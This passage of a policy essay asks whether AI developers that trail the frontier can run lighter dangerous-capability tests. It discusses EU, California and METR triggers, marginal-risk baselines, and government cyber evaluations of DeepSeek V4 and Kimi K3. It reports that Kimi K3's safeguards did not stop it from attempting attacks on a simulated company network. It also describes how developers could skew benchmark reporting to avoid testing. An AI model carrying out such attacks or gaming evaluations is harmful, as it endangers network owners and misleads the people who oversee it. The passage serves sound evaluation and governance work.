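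METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might apply this. The company runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more people access to it. The doublings alone would require three tests as a company goes from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations. The company would carry out the full assessment before release and at least every six months for its most capable models. METR says it wrote the draft to fit the legal requirements and does not recommend it as sufficient for safety.

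The full assessment is demanding. Signatories must use the best available elicitation methods and get at least as much out of the model as a misuser could. Their testers need relevant expertise and enough time, for which the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum in most cases. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer has searched properly and found none.

A developer can avoid parts of this by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It has to show this separately for each risk:

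1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small increase that adds no material risk.
3. It knows of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model. If its model qualifies, the developer does not need outside testers for that risk and does not have to publish a summary of its risk report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

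This is a sounder comparison than one with frontier models, which may themselves be dangerous. G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, has a similar rule in its policy. It presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be definitely below that threshold.

The Code's version is harder for a trailing developer to use, because the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes a company knows enough about its own models and about any model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. Mistral could hardly know that much about a closed model from Anthropic. It could use one of its own older models, but a new flagship will usually beat its predecessor on at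 least one benchmark. Another company's open-weight model is a possible reference, although Mistral could not learn everything about how the developer trained it from the parameters alone. Developers releasing a smaller or cheaper version of a model they have already tested are most likely to benefit.

The Code's criteria for a safe reference model also have a weakness. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but developers can use any model that was on the market before July 2025, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Some of those models were close to dangerous. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research model without safeguards were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. A trailing developer whose model matched such a reference in capability would also need to match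 its safeguards, which the third requirement is supposed to ensure.

The Code uses a different comparison to decide whether signatories must protect model weights against theft. It requires no security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, even if that downloadable model is unsafe (*Code of Practice*, unofficial edition by Zacherl, 2025). This rule is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. Signatories cannot use the same reasoning to skip dangerous capability tests, because a dangerous open-weight model cannot serve as a safe reference.

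### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also have exceeded $500 million. Such a developer has to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assesses whether its models have reached them. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures.

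The law covers companies based on compute and revenue, regardless of how their models compare with those of rivals, so a company that spends heavily on training and still falls behind remains covered. But SB 53 leaves the company to describe its own approach, which could include light tests with a trigger for full ones. The law's main effect is that outsiders can see what the trigger is and whether the company keeps to it.

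A revenue threshold spares small developers the costs that the case for light testing emphasises, but revenue measures what a company can afford and is a poor guide to danger. Investment can also pay for a large training run before a company has any sales. SuperFreshAI puts Magic's funding at $515 million, though the company has no public product. If a company like that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it could stay outside California's framework duty until its revenue reached the threshold. The EU makes more limited allowances for size. Smaller signatories of the Code may put less detail in their reports and can ask the Commission's AI Office for help with outside testing, but their size does not exempt them from testing.

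### Which trailing developers each trigger covers

The table applies these rules to five invented developers that all trail the frontier in late 2026. The entries for METR's template assume that each developer has adopted it and set its thresholds near the level of early 2024.

| Trailing developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, revenue in the billions | Covered by presumption, but can contest it | Covered, including the framework duty | Full tests if any score reaches a threshold |
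| Medium-sized company: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, revenue of $200 million | Covered by presumption, but can contest it | Missed on compute and revenue | Full tests if any score reaches a threshold |
| Well-funded start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, almost no revenue | Covered by presumption, but can contest it | No framework duty | Full tests if any score reaches a threshold |
| Company that trains cheaply on a stronger model's outputs: 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total | Missed by the presumption; covered if its capabilities match the most advanced or the Commission designates it | Missed on compute | Full tests if any score reaches a threshold |
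| Small developer of a biological design tool: 10²² operations | Missed by the presumption, and possibly not a general-purpose model | Missed on compute | Full tests because of the training data |

The fourth developer is the hardest case for a compute threshold. It trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the benefit of the stronger model's training, so its model can do more than its own training compute suggests. Benchmarks avoid this problem because they measure the finished model. The EU could bring the company under its rules through a direct evaluation of the model or a decision by the Commission, but someone would first have to notice that the model needed scrutiny. The stronger model's developer may also have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and the fourth developer's model may not refuse them.

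METR's template does best in the table partly because it is voluntary. A company that would rather not test can decline to adopt it, whereas the large company in the first row has no such choice in California. Regulators can also apply a compute threshold before a model exists. The two kinds of trigger work well together. Compute can identify which companies must run the light tests, and the scores can then determine which of those companies must run the full ones. Microsoft's framework works this way, although its light tests are general ones.

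### When the frontier moves

The main objection to a trigger tied to the frontier is that it rises as the frontier does, while the level at which a model becomes dangerous stays fixed. Let *F* be the frontier's score on a general index, *g* the gap behind the frontier that qualifies a developer for light testing, and *D* the score at which a model can give dangerous help. Developers must fully test any model that scores *F* − *g* or higher. Every dangerous model therefore gets full tests until *F* − *g* exceeds *D*, after which dangerous models that score below *F* − *g* get only light tests.

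Suppose *D* is 150, *g* is 10 and the frontier is at 155. The trigger is then at 145, so a model that scores 152 needs full tests. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured, the trigger passes the danger level after about four months. After a year, the frontier is at 169 and the trigger at 159, so a new model that scores 152 doesn't need full tests. It can do as much harm as the first one unless defences have improved or attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The number of dangerous models exempt from full tests also grows every year, because more developers can afford to train them.

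The EU's definition is open to this objection because it refers to the most advanced models. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations stays fixed until the Commission changes it, which the Act requires when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It is unclear whether that means lowering or raising the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a threshold meant to catch that capability should fall. But the most advanced models may use more compute each year, so a threshold meant to single them out should rise. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but the definition that the threshold is supposed to serve depends on which models are the most advanced.

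METR's template avoids the problem by fixing the threshold at a past date. Fernhill's 47% on ProtocolQA is above the 45% threshold however far the leaders have advanced since. METR does not present the date as a reply to the objection, and it describes pre-frontier models partly in relative terms, as substantially behind the cutting edge. But the thresholds a company fills in would not change as the frontier advances.

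Every developer that keeps improving eventually crosses a fixed threshold. A developer eight months behind the frontier crosses it eight months after the leaders and can then no longer rely on its lag. By late 2026 the better-known trailing developers had long since crossed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models whose scores METR gives as a guide, is at 130 on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at about 150. With thresholds near early 2024 levels, only much weaker developers would qualify for light testing, and the policy would in effect require full testing from companies like DeepSeek.

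A company in that position would probably want a later date. METR offers early 2024 only as an example, and its template lets companies revise their thresholds if they publish the change. But if a company moved the date forward every year, it would soon have a moving threshold again. G42's rule suggests a better approach, which is to raise the threshold only after full tests find that a more capable model is clearly below the danger level. The threshold could then rise to each level of capability that testers had cleared, but would have to stop at the first level where they found dangerous help or could not rule it out.

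## The case for full testing at any distance from the frontier

A threshold that stops rising at the first dangerous level depends little on who leads the market. People who want full testing at any distance from the frontier go further and ignore a developer's lag altogether. They think every developer should find out whether its model can help cause severe harm, even if a stronger model exists elsewhere.

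Safety engineers have traditionally judged a hazard by how severe and how likely the harm is, both before and after precautions. Many AI developers now rely on marginal risk instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk sensible in general but competitors an unusual baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths.

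European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That works well if the existing trains are acceptably safe, but it is much less clear that today's AI models are.

### A world without AI or a world with today's models

Supporters of full testing can accept marginal risk as a standard as long as the baseline stays fixed. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two possible baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline is used.

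The choice of baseline can decide the result. On the earlier invented scale, there is one serious attack per decade at capability 40 and five at 60. Suppose that harmful users have a capability of 40 without AI, and that two companies, Ashdown and Birch, each offer a model that raises them to 60. Against a pre-AI baseline, each model adds four attacks per decade. Against a post-AI baseline, each company can report no added risk because the other's model already raises users to 60.

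Both reports would be accurate. If only one company withdrew its model, there would still be five attacks per decade. But if both did, there would be one, so under the post-AI baseline neither company is counted as responsible for the other four. The pre-AI baseline overcounts, since the two companies' figures add up to eight, but that is the safer mistake when deciding whether to test.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have developed the cancer even without exposure at that mine. Some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect its workers.

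*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search. It warns against comparing the model with every other available model, because some widely available ones already lack sufficient safeguards and can cause significant harm. If those were the baseline, developers could come to accept progressively more dangerous models.

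A fixed baseline is also easier to estimate for some risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert opinion, and then works out how much the models add. Loss of control doesn't fit this method as neatly, because its baseline in a world without AI is zero.

### How small increases add up

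Alaga and Chen warn that under a post-AI baseline, each model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. If each release raises the total risk by 2%, the risk after *n* releases is 1.02ⁿ times its original level.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 2% |
| 3rd | 2% | 6% |
| 5th | 2% | 10% |
| 10th | 2% | 22% |
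| 35th | 2% | 100% |

Every release in the table is acceptable if each developer may add up to 5% to the current level of risk, but the third release exceeds a limit set at 5% above the original level. Measuring from the current level also lets a company split a large increase into small ones, since three steps of 2% have the same effect as one of about 6%. If ten developers each made four releases a year, and each release added 2%, the total risk would more than double in that year.

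This arithmetic applies only to releases that add something, and many trailing models may add nothing. The leading developers are therefore responsible for much of the growth that worries Alaga and Chen.

Trailing developers can still contribute to this rise in risk. A developer that has run only a few general benchmarks would probably not notice that its model had added 2% to the risk. And by the time a trailing model reaches a level of risk 22% above the original, the leaders' releases have made that level look normal.

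Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. This requires someone to know the total risk. Dangerous capability tests can provide at least part of that information, unlike rankings of general capability.

### Competitors in safety frameworks

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models as a baseline. OpenAI's had a whole section on the subject, and Microsoft's mentioned available open-weight models. Amazon's referred only to "existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold also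 counted as a reference.

Most of these provisions were recent. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included their references in frameworks published in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

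Williams and colleagues describe two ways such clauses could erode safety standards. It could happen quickly, if one developer weakens its safeguards and its competitors do the same to avoid a commercial disadvantage, so that the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. It could also happen slowly, if several companies each make a small reduction that seems reasonable by itself and nobody notices the total.

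Both claims are predictions. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that it had not yet faced the situation it was preparing for, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue. The frameworks changed quickly, but a change in a policy document is weaker evidence of erosion than a company removing a safeguard.

### From weaker safeguards to fewer tests

The GovAI brief is about companies lowering their safeguards, not about whether a trailing developer can test less. Its reasoning also applies to testing, though some parts apply better than others.

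The slow mechanism applies best to testing. A company that lowers a safeguard can record, explain and announce that decision, but a developer that skips a test may not know that it has increased the risk, so it has nothing to announce. Small increases are even more likely to go unnoticed if nobody measures them.

The brief's doubts about comparing models also apply here. Before lowering its safeguards, a company would have to establish that a competitor's model is at least as capable, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues consider all of this difficult, partly because companies keep information about their safeguards confidential. A company may struggle to assess even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed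 the threshold that required them. A trailing developer that skips dangerous capability tests would have to make the comparison without having properly examined its own model, and while knowing little about its competitor.

The quick mechanism applies less well to testing. If a competitor offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, some attackers will switch to it, and a company's own filters then prevent fewer attacks. A company's own tests, however, remain just as informative when a competitor skips testing. Tests also don't annoy customers as refusals can, but they cost money and delay the launch. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for testers, or about a month, which a developer that skips the tests could use to win customers. Its competitors may then be tempted to skip theirs.

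Legal liability might discourage developers from testing. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them may find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. A company that never tested would have no such record against it, although a court could still ask what it should have known. Requiring testing would remove any legal advantage of not knowing about a risk.

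The brief therefore gives every developer a reason to test its own model for dangerous capabilities, whatever its competitors do, but much less reason to think that all those tests must be full.

### Other people's recklessness

A blunter, moral objection to marginal risk is that other people's recklessness rarely excuses one's own. A drunk driver can't defend himself by arguing that the road was already full of drunk drivers, even if he made it only slightly more dangerous. On this view, companies should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, and a method that lets each company treat the others' behaviour as fixed makes agreement less likely.

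A rough calculation adds to this objection. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If ten companies are responsible for an unacceptable total risk, each one's share is about a tenth, and a tenth of a serious risk of human extinction is still unacceptable.

But risk does not divide evenly among developers. Suppose that each of *n* companies independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the last company to join adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. If *p* is 1% and there are ten companies, the total is 9.6% and the tenth company adds 0.9 percentage points, so an even division is about right. If *p* is 80% and there are three companies, the total is 99.2%, of which the first company adds 80 points, the second 16, and the third 3.2.

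The companies' risks are probably not independent either, because they use similar methods. If one company's system turns out to be uncontrollable, the others' may well be too, so the later companies would add even less to the probability of a catastrophe. But more companies could also mean fiercer competition and more risk-taking by all of them, which would raise that probability.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, and a trailing developer's contribution can be far below its proportional share. But the reply is less convincing as a defence of that developer. The third company adds only 3.2 points because the first two have left so little safety to lose. If they stopped, it would account for the full 80 points with the same model. The moral objection doesn't depend on equal shares, but it mainly concerns whether to build or release a dangerous model. A developer first has to find out whether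 its model is dangerous, and the objection doesn't determine how thorough the tests should be.

### How the companies defend their clauses

The companies argue that no single developer controls the total risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the idea of reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

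OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents its clause as a response to changes in the frontier landscape. OpenAI's safeguards can't reduce overall risk as much if a competitor has already released a dangerous system. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

The table shows the most recent wording found for each company. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying its framework when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) in August.

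| Company and version | What a competitor's model can affect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its justification for going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high | It must explain the comparison, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to promote regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. |
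| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires in one area of risk | It must rigorously confirm the competitor's release, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Whether it accepts the remaining risk of misuse, and how strongly it protects the model's weights | For misuse, it also considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and past incidents. An internal body must approve the release. |

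Anthropic and the GovAI brief both warn that the least careful developers could set the standard, but they draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic is concerned that this will happen if careful companies stop development, while the brief warns against careful companies lowering their safeguards to match. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for the brief's concern. If the company has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly advanced models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying its own models if necessary. That commitment applies only to models capable of automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

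The need to set the pace is a weak reason for a trailing developer to skip tests. If a company eight months behind the leaders spends another month on testing, the frontier advances at the same speed. The company already has no influence over the most advanced models, so the delay doesn't reduce that influence, though it may lose the company customers.

The clauses don't excuse companies from testing either. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the existing risks from other developers' models. Its risk reports must include evidence about dangerous capabilities, and for one of its biological and chemical thresholds, it suggests using a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline. Google first tests a model against its own fixed baseline and considers competitors only when it weighs the risk that remains. If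 other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it concludes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, from 2021, for biological and chemical help. A trailing developer that copied any of these policies would still have to find out what its model could do.

### What a cheap screen could clear

Someone who accepts all this might still object that full tests for every model would occupy scarce testers with models that a quick screen could clear. Suppose that developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and that there are enough testers for 40 full assessments. If the testers choose models at random, they can expect to examine two of the dangerous ones. If a quick screen first flags nine of the dangerous models and 30 of the 190 harmless ones, the testers can fully assess all 39 and find the nine dangerous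 ones, assuming that full tests make no mistakes.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, give this approach a legal and scientific basis. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so regulators should not demand a test if a less burdensome one is equally effective, or if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. They suggest starting with tests that need few resources and whose failure is informative, since a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed under realistic conditions. If the model succeeds, or the result is unclear, testers move on to harder tests until they are confident in their estimate of the risk.

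Their example is an attacker who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest of their three tests, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that cannot exploit the flaw even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger because real attackers get no such hint. BountyBench better reflects how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there were signs of higher risk.

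Some of the companies with the most demanding frameworks also accept lighter requirements in some cases. Google may use a quicker assessment to check whether a model behind the frontier needs a full one. Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work when deciding who must provide a detailed risk analysis.

Supporters of full testing can point to the tenth dangerous model, which the screen missed. Finding it would take another 161 full assessments, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the model could do. If it could help a novice cause a pandemic, the extra assessments might be justified. But they would require about five times as many testers as the world has now, and until there are enough, a rule requiring full tests for all 200 models would probably lead to rushed testing.

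A screen of this kind also gives supporters of full testing much of what they want, because it tests models for danger rather than treating distance from the frontier as proof of safety. Screening can start at different levels for different models. Mougan and colleagues suggest choosing the test based on early signs of risk, such as the training data, the number of potential users and whether the developer plans to release the weights.

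## How a developer can show that its model trails

A screen for dangerous abilities works regardless of where the frontier is. But a developer that wants to test lightly because its model trails has to show that the model is weaker than others at the tasks that matter for severe harm. Most published claims about how far models trail the frontier concern coding, mathematics and general knowledge instead.

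### What a sound claim contains

A developer claiming that its model trails should name the model it is comparing against. "Behind the frontier" is too vague, since the leading models have different strengths and new ones keep appearing. The comparison model must also have gone through full dangerous capability testing, because a lower score is reassuring only if the stronger model was found not to be dangerous.

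Full tests don't always settle whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic could not be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 crossed the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic concluded that the model needed strong safeguards anyway. If a trailing developer's model scored slightly below Opus 4.7 in biology, that would show only that the model was slightly weaker than one that may be dangerous.

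Both models must take the same tests with the same tools, computing budget and effort to get past refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), came close to this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It controlled the budgets and the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to check that it had set the model up properly.

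The developer needs separate results for each risk area, because an average can hide a strength in one of them. CAISI's overall estimate gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. If a model trailed the leader by 300 points in four of these fields and was level in cyber skills, its overall estimate would still be roughly 240 points behind. CAISI also did not test for help with biological weapons, so its evaluation could not support a claim to trail in that area.

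Finally, the claim needs margins of error. CAISI estimates ability in the way that exam researchers do, by fitting a difficulty to every task and an ability to every model. On its scale, a model with ability *c* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *c*)/400))

so 400 extra points make the odds of success ten times as high. The table gives CAISI's estimates for four models, with 95% margins, and three of the test results behind them.

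| Model | Overall ability | Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Software (PortBench) | Science (FrontierScience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 71% | 78% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 46% | 60% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 32% | 44% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 32% | 41% | 74% |

DeepSeek's model is 460 points behind GPT-5.5. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on this gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, so the gap is far too large to be measurement error. GPT-5.4 mini is 51 points behind DeepSeek's model, but the margin of error is about 54, so OpenAI could not use these figures to claim that GPT-5.4 mini trails it.

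### Why general scores are a poor substitute

Few developers have evidence of this kind, and a general index is much cheaper. How much they can learn from it depends on how closely dangerous ability correlates with general ability. Suppose model A trails model B by one standard deviation (a typical difference between models) on general tests. If the correlation between general scores and scores in some risk area is *r*, and both follow a normal distribution, the chance that A still beats B in that area is Φ(−*r*/√(2(1 − *r*²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

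| Correlation | Chance that A is ahead in a given risk area | Chance that A is ahead in at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 57% |

The last column assumes that surprises in different areas are independent. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a clearly weaker model has a one-in-five chance of being the more dangerous one in at least one area.

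In CAISI's results for four models, cyber scores correlate at 0.99 with software scores and at 0.77 with science scores. Four models are far too few to establish either figure, and the second depends entirely on GPT-5.5, which scores highest in every area. Without GPT-5.5, the correlation between cyber and science scores is −1, because Claude Opus 4.6 is the best of the remaining three at cyber tasks and the worst at science. Correlations across a wide range of models can be high simply because newer models are better at most things. A trailing developer usually needs to compare models with fairly similar capabilities, and the correlation among those is likely to be weaker.

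Two tests of the same skill can also give different results. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists eight models' scores on both DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, which test models on long software engineering tasks. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.66. Different companies ran the two tests with different scaffolding, which probably lowers the correlation, but anyone who combines published scores from several sources has the same problem.

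CAISI's data offer no such check for biology. The best available evidence is how developers have rated the same model in different areas. Meta rated Muse Spark, before safeguards, as "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons but only "moderate" for cyberattacks. Google found the opposite pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached the company's alert threshold for cyber skills but stayed below the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two companies set their thresholds differently, so the ratings can't show which model is stronger. But a single rating for each model would have hidden an important difference between the two areas.

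A model can trail another model on some tasks and lead it on others, even when the same company developed both. The Future of Life Institute records that Claude Opus 4.7 scored below Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos Preview on two biological design tasks, but above it on one of two tasks that simulate political influence campaigns.

Some of this unevenness comes from training, because developers choose what to train for. Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training while preserving its other abilities. A developer could also raise one ability, either on purpose or as a side effect of adding data for a profitable use. xAI gave Grok 4.6 extra training on records of programmers' work and on engineering texts. The model came first on a test of legal work, with 15.8% against 11.7% for Claude Opus 5, but scored 31.9% on SWE-Marathon, against 50% for Opus 5.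 LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Grok 4.6 was consistently near the top of the company's biology benchmarks, including one on pathogen surveillance. These benchmarks measure ordinary research skills, some of which would also be useful to an attacker.

Differences in elicitation also make scores hard to compare, and more effort doesn't always raise them. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests with Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on reasoning and is meant for the hardest problems, than without it. A tester who used only that mode would have underestimated the risk. Scaffolding also affects scores. xAI lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 69% on DeepSWE, two points above Grok 4.6. With the standard scaffolding used for Grok 4.6, K3 scores 67.3%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, and the gap almost disappears.

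Tuning a model to benchmarks makes it look closer to the frontier than it is, which is the safer error when a developer claims to trail. But developers tune for high scores because these help sell their models. If a low score also excused them from expensive tests, developers would have a reason to report results from the cheapest setting, use poor scaffolding or leave out the benchmarks on which their models do best. The outside auditor in METR's template leaves less room for this.

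### DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's

DeepSeek is unusual in having published an estimate of its own lag. Its technical paper says that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports, and compares V4 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI estimates the lag at about eight months, which would make V4 roughly equal to GPT-5.

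Using only the benchmark scores that DeepSeek published, CAISI calculates that V4 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. So DeepSeek's written estimate put V4 further behind the frontier than those scores do, but not as far behind as CAISI's own estimate does.

The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so its setup was probably not faulty. V4 scored between 96% and 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on each. It fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which use non-public questions. V4 scored 46% on abstract puzzles (Opus 4.6 scored 63%), 44% on rewriting programs in another language (Opus 60%), and 32% on cyber challenges (Opus 46%).

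CAISI's figure is better for judging general capability, because private questions are harder to tune for and CAISI chose its tests in advance. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, so its choice of tests also deserves scrutiny, but Epoch AI's index independently suggests the same lag.

A trailing developer still couldn't rely on either number to make its case. V4 hardly trailed in mathematics but trailed by a lot in cyber skills, so a lag averaged over five fields is a poor guide to how far behind it was in any one of them. CAISI's evaluation also included nothing relevant to biological weapons. The cyber score is less certain than it looks, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

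### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3

Moonshot came closer to a proper claim when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it named two comparison models. In its launch post, the company ranked K3's overall performance below that of two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Press coverage was more enthusiastic. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost.

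The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model's cyber skills within a week, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports Moonshot's statement in this area. They first used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 on none.

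The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

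These results show how little a general score can reveal about cyber skills. On DeepSWE, K3 was five points behind the best model on xAI's list, and on SWE-Marathon it beat GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging K3's cyber skills by its programming would have placed it much nearer the frontier than the exploit test did. For another model, programming scores could understate cyber skills instead.

Although K3 trails the frontier, it completed the whole attack on a simulated network by itself in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

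The samples are also small. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%, using a 95% interval. Zero successes on 41 flaws is consistent with a rate of up to about 9%. The institutes call their assessment preliminary and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone because of how the model was hosted. The evidence is still strong enough to support a claim that K3 trails the leaders in cyber skills, but a claim about biology would need tests that the two institutes didn't run.

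### What seven developers claim and publish

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest check on which companies test for dangerous capabilities. The institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and a survey up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts used it to grade the companies. The risk assessment grade covers dangerous capability tests, elicitation and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral failed.

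The table combines the index with the developers' own statements and independent measurements. "None found" means that a search turned up nothing. "Not checked" means that no search was made, so it supports no conclusion about the company.

| Developer | Its statement about distance | Dangerous capability results it published | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | "Frontier or near-frontier" in knowledge work (Grok 4.6) | Four cyber tests and seven biology and chemistry tests (Grok 4.6) | LatchBio: near the top in biology. Artificial Analysis: 50 or below, leader at 58 |
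| Mistral | None found | None found (Mistral Large 3) | Artificial Analysis: 50 or below, leader at 58 |
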